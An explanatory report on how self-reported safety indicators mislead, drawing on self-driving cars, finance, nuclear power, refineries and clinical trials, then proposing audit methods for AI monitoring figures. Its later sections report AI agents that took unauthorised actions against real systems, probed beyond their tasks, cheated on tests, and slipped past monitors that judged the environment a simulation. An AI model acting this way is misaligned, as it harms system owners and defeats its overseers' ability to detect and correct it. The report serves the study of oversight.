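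Researchers and companies both criticized the measure. In a 2018 paper analysing the early reports, Francesca Favarò and colleagues highlighted limitations of the regulation and trends in the data. In January 2020, Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements show whether a self-driving car is ready for commercial use. A month later, Waymo said the measure gave no relevant insight into its system's abilities. Both companies had an interest in avoiding an unflattering comparison, but they were also near the top of the ranking, which makes their criticism more credible.

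Reporting disengagements may also have encouraged unsafe behaviour, because a company that wants a low count has a reason to discourage its test drivers from taking over when in doubt. Google wrote in its first report that it was not trying to minimise disengagements, and that it set its thresholds conservatively to gather data while driving safely. A company with this policy would look worse than one whose drivers hesitated to take over, because it would report more disengagements.

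In April 2025, the DMV released revised rules for comment that would replace disengagements with other events. Companies would report failures that prevent the system from driving reliably, immobilised vehicles, and hard braking. A cautious driver who takes over from a working system would no longer add to the count. Some of these events are also easier for outsiders to observe. Other drivers and firefighters notice when a robotaxi blocks a street, so a company that omitted such cases would risk being contradicted.

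Somebody must still judge whether a system was driving reliably before a fault, and companies still choose their roads. Crash reports provide a further check. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, including vehicles in commercial service. Crashes are more closely related to safety than disengagements are, but serious crashes are rare enough that a small fleet may go a long time without one.

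### What the regulators changed

The EU and California concentrated on different parts of the problem.

| | European Union | California (rules proposed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Common categories and instructions, though platforms still apply their own rules | Technical failures instead of takeovers that a company considers necessary for safety |
| Denominator | Recall can include missed content if platforms search for it | Still mainly miles driven, on roads that the company chooses |
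| Event reported | Still mainly notices and moderation decisions | System failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking |
| Checking | Yearly audits, and a public database of decisions | Mainly comparison with crash reports and with what bystanders see |

California's decision to change which event companies report probably does more to prevent uninformative figures than yearly audits of the old figures would have. An auditor could have confirmed that Apple recorded 28 important disengagements without learning whether its cars were safe. Europe can make less use of this remedy because nobody outside a platform can see all the illegal posts it has missed, whereas bystanders can see a stranded car. The value of Europe's new reports depends largely on whether auditors ask how each platform searched for the content used to calculate its recall figure.

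## How finance, nuclear power, chemical plants and medicine constrain self-chosen figures

Some sectors have dealt with self-reported figures for decades, while regulators of social media and self-driving cars are still rewriting their reporting rules. In the United States, financial regulators let companies choose many of their metrics but expect them to explain the choice. Nuclear regulators prescribe the metrics and also send inspectors. Oil and chemical companies began to count warning signs more systematically after an explosion that their injury statistics had not predicted. Medical researchers have to name the outcomes a trial will measure before it starts.

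### Company metrics with a disclosed definition

Companies that sell shares to the American public publish accounts under common accounting rules. Many add metrics of their own, such as monthly active users, sales per square foot or the number of data breaches. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's financial markets, mostly leaves the choice of these extra metrics to the companies. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (2020) lists what it would generally expect to accompany a metric when managers discuss the company's results:

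- a clear definition, including how the company calculates the metric
- the reasons why the metric is useful to investors
- how managers use it to run or monitor the business.

Companies should also consider whether readers need to know the estimates and assumptions behind a figure. A company that changes its method should consider explaining the change, the reasons for it and its effect on the numbers. If the change is significant, the company may need to recalculate earlier figures. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *SEC Provides Guidance on Disclosure of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics* (2020), advises companies to do all this under the oversight of the board's audit committee.

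The SEC also says that published metrics should not differ materially from those that managers use to run the company. This would be a demanding test for safety figures. Facebook's public proactive rate for hate speech, for example, was far higher than its employees' private estimates of how much the company removed. A company in that position would have to explain why it gives outsiders a different measure from the one its staff use.

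Companies that publish adjusted earnings face a stricter rule. Regulation G, which the SEC adopted in 2003, requires them to also present the comparable figure under the accounting rules and show the adjustments that connect the two. Suppose a company lost $40 million under the accounting rules but announces an adjusted profit of $15 million, leaving out $30 million of pay in shares and $25 million of restructuring costs. It must also present the $40 million loss and show both adjustments, so readers can decide whether pay in shares is a real cost.

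Some evidence suggests that the SEC's intervention helped. A 2008 study by Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay found that the costs companies left out of adjusted earnings were generally less likely to recur after the intervention than before, as they should be if adjusted earnings are to exclude only unusual costs. But the costs that companies labelled as "special items" became more likely to recur, so some managers may have moved ordinary expenses under that label. Readers can see the size of an adjustment from a reconciliation, but they can't tell whether its label is accurate.

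Reconciling an adjusted figure also requires a standard figure to compare it with. The SEC does not treat operating statistics such as subscriber numbers as adjusted financial measures, so companies do not have to reconcile them with anything. AI developers similarly have no standard coverage rate or refusal score with which to reconcile their own safety metrics.

Operating statistics can be badly misleading. In September 2020, BMW agreed to pay $18 million to settle SEC charges over its reported US retail sales, without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC, BMW had paid dealers to classify cars as demonstrators or loan cars so that they would count as sold, and had kept a reserve of unreported sales to use when it was short of its targets. For about two years, demonstrators and loan cars made up more than a quarter of the reported retail sales. The case rested on the general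 ban on misleading investors, and the conduct began years before the 2020 guidance, so it is not evidence that the guidance works. But it shows how much a regulator with access to internal records can learn about what a company counted.

A company can follow the guidance and still publish an uninformative indicator. If an AI developer disclosed that its agents cannot act until a monitor clears them, attentive readers would discount its 100% coverage figure because the design guarantees it, but they would still lack a more informative figure.

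### Reactor indicators and inspections

Operators of American nuclear plants do not choose their main safety indicators. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, they report a common set every quarter to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff review and publish the data. The industry still has some influence, because its trade body drafts the detailed counting instructions that the NRC endorses. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has long criticized the NRC, counts 17 indicators in its article *Reactor Oversight Process*.

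One of them is the number of unplanned *scrams*, or sudden reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation. An operator with three scrams in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3 × 7,000 / 8,000 ≈ 2.6, which the NRC colours green. A fourth would raise the rate to 3.5, above the threshold of 3, and turn the indicator white. Green means the NRC sees no need for extra oversight, and white may bring more of it. Yellow, the next worse colour, leads to specific action by the NRC, and red, the worst, means the NRC considers the loss of safety margin unacceptable.

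The NRC based the threshold between green and white on past performance, setting it at a level that 95% of reactors already met. It based the other thresholds largely on risk, but gave some indicators no red threshold and others neither a yellow nor a red one, because it could not tie them directly to risk data. For example, the NRC rates performance in emergency drills white below 90% and yellow below 70%, but has no red threshold for it.

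In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that fewer than 1% of more than 30,000 indicator reports from nuclear reactors since 2001 had fallen outside the green range. Critics conclude that the indicators rarely distinguish between plants. Green results alone cannot show whether the reactors were well run or the thresholds were so lenient that nearly every reactor already met them.

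Suppose an indicator is green 99% of the time at a well-run plant and 90% of the time at a deteriorating one. A green result is then only 99 / 90 = 1.1 times as likely at the well-run plant. If all 17 indicators were like this and independent of one another, a full set of greens would be about 1.1¹⁷ ≈ 5 times as likely there, which is fairly good evidence that a plant is well run. In practice, a plant may have one serious problem that none of the 17 indicators detects.

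In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. One of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) indicators covers coolant leaks, but this leak was too small to trigger it, and the NRC had regarded the plant as a good performer.

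The NRC also relies on inspections, which found problems at many plants with green indicators. Its inspectors verify the data that operators submit, and its staff assess each plant on both the indicators and the inspection results. Every plant receives basic inspections, and the NRC adds more after particular events or changes in performance. Inspection findings receive the same four colours as the indicators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* explains that the NRC combines all the colours each quarter to place every reactor in one of five columns, with oversight increasing from left to right. By 2006, more than three-quarters of the plants had spent some time under increased oversight, so the system as a whole did not treat them all alike.

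The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) objected that the NRC was better at finding problems than at getting operators to fix them. Nearly 20% of reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous ten years under heightened oversight. This is a fair criticism of enforcement, but it also means that a plant can get a bad rating and keep it, which readers need to be possible in a rating system. The organisation still prefers this system to its predecessor, which graded plants only every 18 to 24 months in a few broad categories.

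### Injury rates at Texas City

Even a common, well-defined metric can measure the wrong thing. American employers record injuries under federal definitions and usually report them per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 people. Most oil refineries have an injury rate of this kind, and BP relied on it heavily.

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP then set up an independent panel, usually called the Baker Panel, to review safety at its US refineries. The panel found that BP had mainly used injury rates to measure *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). But injury rates mostly reflect personal accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions. BP had become better at preventing these, and the panel concluded that this improvement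 had given it "a false sense of confidence" that it was also controlling the risk of a major accident.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the injury rate and process safety losses at BP's Texas City refinery diverged in the year before the explosion. In March 2004, a burst pipe caused a fire and $30 million in damage. In May, a contractor died in a fall. In July, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. A month later, the refinery's process safety manager told plant managers that Texas City had had $136 million in process safety losses so far that year, over 90% of the total for all of BP's refineries.

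BP therefore had a more relevant indicator, and that indicator showed very poor results. According to the Baker Panel, BP tracked some process safety metrics but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. It also combined the refineries' data before formally reporting to senior managers, so those reports did not give separate results for each refinery. The federal workplace regulator also paid too little attention to process safety. CBS News reported the Chemical Safety Board's finding that the regulator focused on sites with high injury rates and had carried out only one process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998.

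A refinery's injury count can fall while its explosion risk stays the same. Suppose a refinery has 20 injuries a year from slips and vehicles, and its yearly chance of a major explosion is 2% if its equipment is in good condition and 20% if it is not. Better boots and slower driving halve the injuries in either case but don't change the chance of an explosion. A year without an explosion is also weak evidence that the equipment is in good condition, since such a year is only 98 / 80 ≈ 1.2 times as likely with good equipment as with bad.

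Counting how often relief valves open to release excess pressure would be much more informative. If they open 10 times a year at the refinery in good condition and 40 times a year at the one in bad condition, six months of counting would usually be enough to tell the two refineries apart.

The Baker Panel recommended using *lagging* indicators, which count harm or failures that have already happened, together with *leading* ones, which measure the condition of the safeguards. In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard that arranges process safety indicators in four tiers:

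| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with the most serious consequences | A leak that causes a major fire |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak of a flammable liquid |
| 3 | Events that put safety systems under strain | A relief valve opens |
| 4 | How well the site maintains and operates its safeguards | Overdue equipment inspections |

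The standard defines the first two tiers in detail so that companies can publish comparable figures. The lower tiers are mainly for internal use, and each site chooses measures that suit its equipment. Outsiders therefore seldom see the figures that would give the earliest warning, and would find them hard to compare between sites.

It is hard to say how much the tiers have improved safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board lists standards for process safety indicators among the positive changes in the industry. ISHN's *US Chemical Safety Board report marks 20th anniversary* reports that all but one of the board's 26 recommendations after Texas City have been successfully closed. This is evidence that people acted on the recommendations, but not that explosions have become rarer.

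Precursor counts also depend on people reporting the events. The Baker Panel thought BP's refineries probably underreported incidents and near misses. After the March 2004 fire, BP's own investigators had warned that incentives at Texas City "may encourage hiding mistakes".

### Registering outcomes before a clinical trial

Medical researchers choose which outcomes their own trials will measure, but they must choose before they know the results. Many countries require them to enter these outcomes in a public registry that dates each entry. CONSORT, a widely used guideline for reporting trials, allows later changes if the researchers declare and explain them.

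A trial's result can depend on how its outcome is defined. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in the two groups of patients, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94 depending on the definition. The lowest value indicates a large difference between the groups and the highest almost none, so researchers who could pick a definition after seeing all eight results could report either.

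*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether registration prevents this. It covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the reported outcomes with those the researchers had specified before the trial. The specified outcomes came from a pre-trial protocol where possible, and otherwise from the registry.

| | Result |
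|---|---|
| Trials with at least one undeclared discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Primary (main) outcomes reported correctly | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly | 55% |
| New outcomes added without a declaration | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| New outcomes declared as new | 14% |

Goldacre and colleagues counted every undeclared change, including changes to minor outcomes, and did not judge whether it made the treatment look better, so the 87% is not the share of trials with misleading conclusions. Only 13 trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the five journals, replied that in the articles they checked they had found no inconsistencies that would justify changing the interpretation.

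Other studies give stronger reasons to suspect bias. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis of 389 trials, a third of which had changed a registered primary outcome. Those trials reported larger effects than the rest. In a 2009 study, 19 of the 23 discrepancies that researchers could assess favoured a statistically significant result. Legitimate reasons for changing an outcome would probably not produce such a lopsided pattern on their own.

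Registration may still have done a lot of good. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to declare their outcomes in advance. Other changes may account for part of the drop, such as improvements in ordinary care, which make it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. But the drop is large, and is what one would expect if researchers had previously been free to choose their best result.

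The weak point is enforcement. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The New England Journal of Medicine* argued that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison took the researchers one to seven hours per trial.

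Editors at *Annals* also objected that the original outcomes can turn out to be poor or wrong. They can, which is why CONSORT permits declared changes. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after planning it, and they identify both as additions in their paper.

### Which remedies carry over to AI

Each remedy would add something different to Anthropic's statement that its online monitor checks 100% of agents' actions on its main internal platform:

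| Remedy | What it would add to the 100% figure | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed definitions | What counts as an action, and whether an agent can act without clearance | The catch rate, if the company prefers not to publish it |
| Common metrics with inspection | The same denominator for every developer, and inspectors who check the count | Dangers that neither the metrics nor the inspectors cover |
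| Outcome and precursor measures | Harmful actions that got through, monitor outages and overdue alerts | Harm that nobody detects |
| Registration in advance | The catch rate that the developer would consider too low, stated before the test | A weak test, or a changed criterion that nobody notices |

Disclosed definitions are the easiest to adopt, and they can work even when methods change if developers recalculate older results. Suppose a developer introduces a new monitor and a new set of test cases, and the catch rate rises from 70% to 85%. If the old monitor scores 84% on the new cases, nearly all the increase came from easier cases. A developer that keeps its old monitors can run this comparison whenever it changes the test. Anthropic already does something similar when it includes updated scores for older models in its system cards.

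The NRC's thresholds would be harder to copy. The NRC had years of data from about 100 reactors whose designs changed slowly. If five AI developers each reported a figure every quarter, regulators would have 20 results a year, and a threshold that 95% of them met would depend entirely on the worst one. A threshold based on last year's models might also be irrelevant to this year's. Regulators could base thresholds on risk instead, but even the NRC could not do so for all its indicators, and there is much less data on how AI failures lead to serious harm.

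Inspection is easier to transfer to AI because it does not require a settled metric. An inspector who visits an AI developer can ask about a kind of agent that is newer than the reporting rules. The NRC also offers a model for handling sensitive figures. It withholds details of reactor security from the public so that attackers cannot use them, but still includes security in its assessments. A regulator could do the same with the cases that an AI monitor misses.

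Measuring outcomes and precursors together addresses the rarity of serious incidents most directly. A version for AI agents might place this summer's attack on Hugging Face in the top tier and an agent that leaves its test environment without harming anyone in the second. The third tier could include attempts that a monitor blocked, and the fourth could include monitor outages and late human reviews. A developer with no top-tier incidents in a year would still have lower-tier figures to report, and those could show poor performance.

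One difficulty with applying this to AI is that a blocked attempt is counted only if the monitor detects it, whereas a relief valve opens under pressure whether or not anyone recognises the danger. The third-tier figure would therefore need to be reported with the monitor's catch rate, the share of attempts it detects.

The more serious difficulty is that a precursor is informative only if it shares causes with the accident, and BP's injury rate did not. An agent that carelessly deletes the wrong files may reveal little about whether another would deliberately deceive its developer. Unlike pressure in a pipe, a capable model might also avoid the minor misbehaviour that would give it away, so a fall in precursors may be harder to interpret at an AI company than at a refinery. This possibility is why METR found it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly.

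Registration suits safety tests particularly well because a developer decides when to run them and usually knows beforehand which ones it will use. Before testing a new model, it could register the version of each test, the number of attempts, the grading method and the result that would count as a pass. If publishing these details would help attackers or let the test questions leak into training data, the developer could leave a sealed copy with an outside body. Registration is less useful for figures tracked continuously, such as the share of research led by AI, because the developer has often seen most of the data before deciding how to present them.

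Rapid change is less of an obstacle if developers follow the CONSORT approach and declare what they changed. METR, for instance, published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under its usual rule for cheating and under two alternatives. A developer could likewise report the registered score next to one from a better method, so readers could see how much the change affected the result.

Someone would still have to compare the registered tests with the published results. The trials in COMPare averaged about 14 specified outcomes, and checking a single trial took up to a working day. A system card can contain hundreds of scores, so a register would need a common format that software could help to check. The checker would also need a way to publish discrepancies without the developer's consent, since the medical journals that printed the faulty reports rejected most of the corrections they were sent.

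## Audit methods that expose empty indicators

If a developer registers its tests in advance, others can check whether it kept to its plan. But an indicator in the plan may have been empty from the start. To find out, an auditor has to test the indicator itself, much as an electrician tests a smoke alarm with smoke instead of reading its maintenance record. The procedure below combines checks that accountants, software engineers and statisticians already use.

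| Step | What the auditor needs | What the step produces | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trace the definition to the raw data | The exact definition, the code behind the figure and the original records | A list of the events that enter the figure and those that don't | Events that nobody recorded stay invisible |
| 2. Describe an unsafe state in which the indicator would still look good | The definition and an account of how the system works | A specific way for the figure to mislead | Depends on the auditor's imagination |
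| 3. Recompute with other denominators and thresholds | The records behind the figure | A range of defensible values | Errors in the records affect every value |
| 4. Check whether the indicator has ever moved | Past values, and the dates of changes to the system | Evidence of whether the figure responds to events | A flat line may also mean that nothing changed |
| 5. Insert seeded faults | Known bad cases, harmless look-alikes and a safe place to run them | A catch rate with a margin of error | Applies only to faults like the seeded ones |
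| 6. Compare with known incidents | Incident reports that do not come from the indicator's own data | A list of incidents that the indicator registered or missed | Incidents are few, and somebody had to notice them |
| 7. Measure the same property independently | Separate data and people who can judge them | A second estimate | Expensive, and may share the original's blind spots |

Outsiders can often attempt steps 2 and 4 with public documents, but the other steps require access to the developer's records or systems. If step 2 shows that the indicator could not have come out badly, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the auditor can report this and skip the remaining steps.

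### Following one figure back to its source

Suppose a developer reports that its agents stayed within their permissions in 99.9% of last quarter's sessions. An auditor reads the code and finds that the developer divided 1,000 violations by the 1,000,000 sessions in a database.

Financial auditors trace the accounts back to the receipts to find invented entries, and the receipts to the accounts to find missing ones. Here, every session in the database matches a record on the computers where the agents ran, but about 50,000 sessions on those computers are missing from the database. The database stores a session only if it ends normally, so it omits any session in which an employee stopped an agent in alarm.

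The auditor also learns that the developer counts a violation only after a reviewer confirms it. The monitor flagged 15,000 sessions, but the reviewers had time to check only 5,000, in which they confirmed 1,000 violations. The developer counted the other 10,000 flagged sessions as clean.

Tracing is especially good at finding systematic gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it changed a risk rating retroactively. An auditor who picked a few chats from each source and checked each for a filter verdict would probably have found the problem, because a gap that affects every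 chat of one kind shows up in the first one checked. This method would be much less likely to catch a filter that failed on one chat in a million.

For step 2, the auditor imagines that the invented developer's agents break their permissions in one session out of ten. The monitor would flag far more sessions, but the reviewers could still examine only 5,000. Even if they confirmed a violation in every one, the developer would report 99.5%, the lowest figure it can report with its present staff.

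Step 3 produces several other values from the same records:

| What the auditor changes | Violations / sessions | Share without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 / 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Counts violations that reviewers had dismissed as minor | 2,000 / 1,000,000 | 99.8% |
| Assumes that unreviewed flags contain as many violations as reviewed ones | 3,000 / 1,000,000 | 99.7% |
| Adds the stopped sessions, after finding violations in 30 of a sample of 500 | 4,000 / 1,050,000 | 99.6% |
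| Counts only sessions in which an agent ran into a limit on its permissions | 1,000 / 20,000 | 95.0% |

The last value differs most because the agent had no opportunity to break a rule in 98% of sessions. The developer could defend several of these values, and a reader who sees only the highest will not know how much the result depends on which one the developer chose.

Over eight quarters the figure stayed between 99.88% and 99.93%, and it was highest in a quarter when a third of the reviewers were working on something else. The remaining reviewers confirmed fewer violations, so the figure improved because supervision had become weaker. The auditor could see this only because staffing had changed, since under stable conditions both a good indicator and an empty one can produce a steady figure.

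### Mutation testing and seeded faults

Software engineers have a similar problem with their tests. If a program passes all of them, the program may be correct or the tests may be too weak to find its errors. In 1978, computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward described a way to check the tests, now known as mutation testing. Engineers make many copies of the program, introduce one small error into each, and run the tests on every copy. If a copy passes every test, it contains an error that the tests would miss.

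Suppose a shop's program should automatically approve refunds of up to €100, and its tests try refunds of €50 and €150. An engineer changes "up to €100" to "less than €100". Both tests still pass, although the program no longer approves a refund of exactly €100. Adding a test for €100 would catch the change. Suppose the engineer makes 200 such changes, 10 of which don't affect what the program does. If the tests catch 152 of the other 190, the mutation score is 152 / 190 = 80%.

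An auditor can test a safety indicator by deliberately introducing faults. The faults should enter where real events do, so that the test covers the whole process and not just the monitor. To test a claim of 100% coverage, the auditor would run a harmless dummy action that bypasses the monitor. If the developer's figure stays at 100%, it does not measure coverage.

For the invented developer, the auditor plants 300 sessions with known violations in an isolated copy of the system, along with 300 harmless sessions that resemble them. The harmless sessions are needed because a monitor that flagged everything would catch every violation. The monitor does well, flagging 270 of the violations and only 9 of the harmless sessions. But the reviewers check only a third of the flags, as usual, and recognise half of the violations they see, so only 45 of the 300 violations, or 15%, reach the published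 figure. If real violations are about as easy to detect, there were about 6,700 of them, not the 1,000 that the developer reported. Its agents then stayed within their permissions in about 99.3% of sessions, which is lower than the published figure could have fallen.

The number of seeded faults determines how much a perfect result can show. Suppose a monitor misses a share *m* of faults of a certain kind. The probability that it catches all of *n* independent faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this probability falls to 5%:

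m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a monitor catches all of 300 seeded faults, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. With 30 faults the bound would be about 10%, and with 3,000 about 0.1%. One miss among 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Even a 1% miss rate may be too high, since it would let through 100 of every 10,000 harmful actions.

The rule assumes that the faults are independent. If testers write 300 faults by varying ten basic ideas, and the monitor catches or misses all the variations on an idea together, the test includes only ten independent faults. The upper bound is then about 26%.

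The bound also holds only for faults like those the auditor seeded. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, point out that fault injection in general requires testers to know already which faults to inject. Mutation testing partly avoids this problem by assuming that most programming errors are small, and that tests good enough to find small errors will also find many larger ones. These assumptions are much weaker for AI monitoring, because an AI agent that deliberately deceives its developer may not resemble a well-behaved agent with a small error.

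### Comparison with incidents and a second measurement

An auditor can use real faults to partly make up for unrealistic seeded ones. Suppose the invented developer's security team handled ten permission breaches last year after employees complained. The indicator's data list two of them as violations, five are awaiting review, and three happened in sessions missing from the database. Ten cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but they confirm that the problems from step 1 affected real events.

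Finally, the auditor draws 2,000 of the million sessions at random and asks security engineers to judge them from the computers' records, without the monitor. They find 14 violations, or 0.7%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 1.2%. The developer's 0.1% is well below this interval, and the engineers' estimate agrees with the one from the seeded faults. If the two estimates had disagreed, the auditor would have had to find out whether the seeded faults were unrealistic or the engineers had overlooked something.

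Independent measurement requires more than having an outsider read the developer's report. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Reviewers who see only a report can find faults in its argument but cannot discover that a monitoring log is incomplete. METR's November study of the pace of research at Anthropic went further by drawing on internal data.

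### A backward test on the incidents of summer 2026

An auditor can also apply Step 6 to a developer's published indicators as a group. The auditor starts with a known incident, lists what the developer had published before it, and asks whether any of it would have made a careful reader more worried.

Several incidents came to light in July and August 2026. In one, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during its tests.

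| Published before the incidents | Did it give warning? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' activity was unmonitored | No | The incident happened in research tests, not in coding work |
| OpenAI: no scheming or sabotage seen in its agents' real use | No | Tests did not count as real use |
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests unusually often | Partly | It was one of the two models involved, but not the main one |
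| Anthropic: misalignment risk in high-stakes settings was "very low" in February | No | An incident in January had gone unnoticed |
| Anthropic: examples of reckless behaviour in system cards | Partly | The behaviour was similar but milder |
| Anthropic: high refusal scores | No | They measure answers to harmful requests, not what agents do during a task |

The indicators that gave some warning described specific bad behaviour, while the reassuring percentages and ratings gave none. OpenAI's coverage figure failed because of its denominator. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal coding rather than research workloads. A reader who took the 0.1% to describe all of the company's agents would have been badly misled.

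OpenAI had better warnings internally. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage, the behaviour began more than two months before the breach, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents in a test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model and found that the model had probed systems outside its task more often as training went on. The rate of this probing would have been a useful leading indicator if OpenAI had tracked and published it at the time.

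Anthropic appears to have had no comparable alarm. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an April incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which suggests that the disclosure prompted the review.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million after finding the January incident that its first scan had missed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about the scan's breadth, but the four known incidents serve as only four seeded faults. By the sample-size rule, a scan that finds four out of four could still miss up to about 53% of such cases.

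Both companies also tested newer safeguards against the incidents. According to Anthropic, its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, and filters already used for Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. But blocking three out of three still leaves an upper bound of 63% on the miss rate. New offline monitors, which look for sabotage and extreme recklessness, missed the most serious case because the model's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. This failure is more informative than the successes because it shows what kind of case the next set of seeded faults should include.

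The backward test has two weaknesses. An auditor who knows what went wrong can easily pick out the relevant sentence from a 200-page system card, but nobody could have acted on every such sentence beforehand. The test also counts missed alarms but not false ones. If METR had reported a high rate of cheating for ten models and only one of them had caused an incident, that rate would be a poor basis for stopping work. A fair test would also cover months without incidents and count each indicator's false alarms.

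### How audits go wrong

An audit is itself a measurement and can be empty in the same ways. Li and colleagues demonstrated this on their own audit of five safety tests, which used two small open models. They altered the test questions and measured how much the scores changed. Trivial changes, such as a different layout, should not affect a score, while changes in meaning usually should. They then divided the effect of the changes in meaning by the effect of the trivial ones. A high ratio suggests that a test responds mainly to what the questions mean.

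They found five kinds of failure that readers could not have detected from the results:

- *Changes that never arrive.* On two tests, one of the layout changes never reached the text that the scoring program read. The score stayed the same because the question had stayed the same.
- *Unreadable answers.* In one case, the program could interpret only 44% of a model's answers and marked the other 56% as wrong.
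- *Unfaithful scoring.* One model scored 99% on a test of stereotyping, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant almost the opposite.
- *Broken pairs.* The program calculated margins of error as if the original and altered questions were unrelated, which made the margins unreliable.
- *A result with two meanings.* On a test of social bias, a model's score did not change at all when the questions mentioned a different group. The model may have been perfectly fair, or it may have been guessing, since it scored 34% with three options to choose from.

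While fixing another fault, Li and colleagues introduced a scoring error that made the measured effect of trivial changes exactly zero and that of changes in meaning 0.2. Their formula replaces a zero in the denominator with 0.01, so the error alone would have produced a ratio of 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, which would have looked like an excellent result.

To prevent such mistakes, they propose six checks that an audit result should pass before anyone relies on it:

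1. The changes reach what the scoring program reads, and it can interpret at least 95% of the answers.
2. The model's original score is clearly better than guessing.
3. The trivial changes have enough effect to serve as a denominator.
4. The margins of error keep each original question together with its altered versions.
5. The report explains whether a change of meaning ought to move the score.
6. After every repair, somebody inspects the new output and adds a test that would catch the old bug.

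None of the ten combinations of model and test passed all six checks. Two failed one or more of the numerical checks, three used scoring methods that nobody had validated, three were unsuitable for the method, and two were promising but unconfirmed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no combination could have passed, because they had only proposed the last two checks and not fully implemented them. The result is therefore not evidence about the quality of the five tests. With two models and 200 questions per test, the study shows that these failures can happen in a real audit, but not how common they are.

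Its most practical recommendation is that auditors publish a log of their own mistakes, including how they found each one, what it would have led readers to believe, and how much fixing it changed the main result. Anthropic does some of this in its assessment of its incidents. It reports that the first scan missed an incident and withdraws the July claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. That claim had relied on what the models wrote while working. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unmistakable.

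An audit can also miss a problem because of the period it covers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. An analysis of that week could not establish how OpenAI had responded to the alarms in May and June.

### Evidence that others can re-examine

Even a sound audit is hard to trust if nobody can repeat it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in AI safety, in which the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Anyone can rerun a standard test of image recognition, but a conclusion that a model poses little risk to infrastructure may come with no traceable method. To reproduce even a simple claim such as "our model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", an outsider would need the prompts, the grading instructions, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model.

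The proposed rule for conference papers also has a middle category, for claims whose evidence only approved reviewers can examine. These claims would count with qualifications, ranking below claims with public evidence and above claims that no outsider can check. System cards could use the same categories, but someone would have to check that developers weren't labeling evidence as dangerous just to avoid scrutiny.

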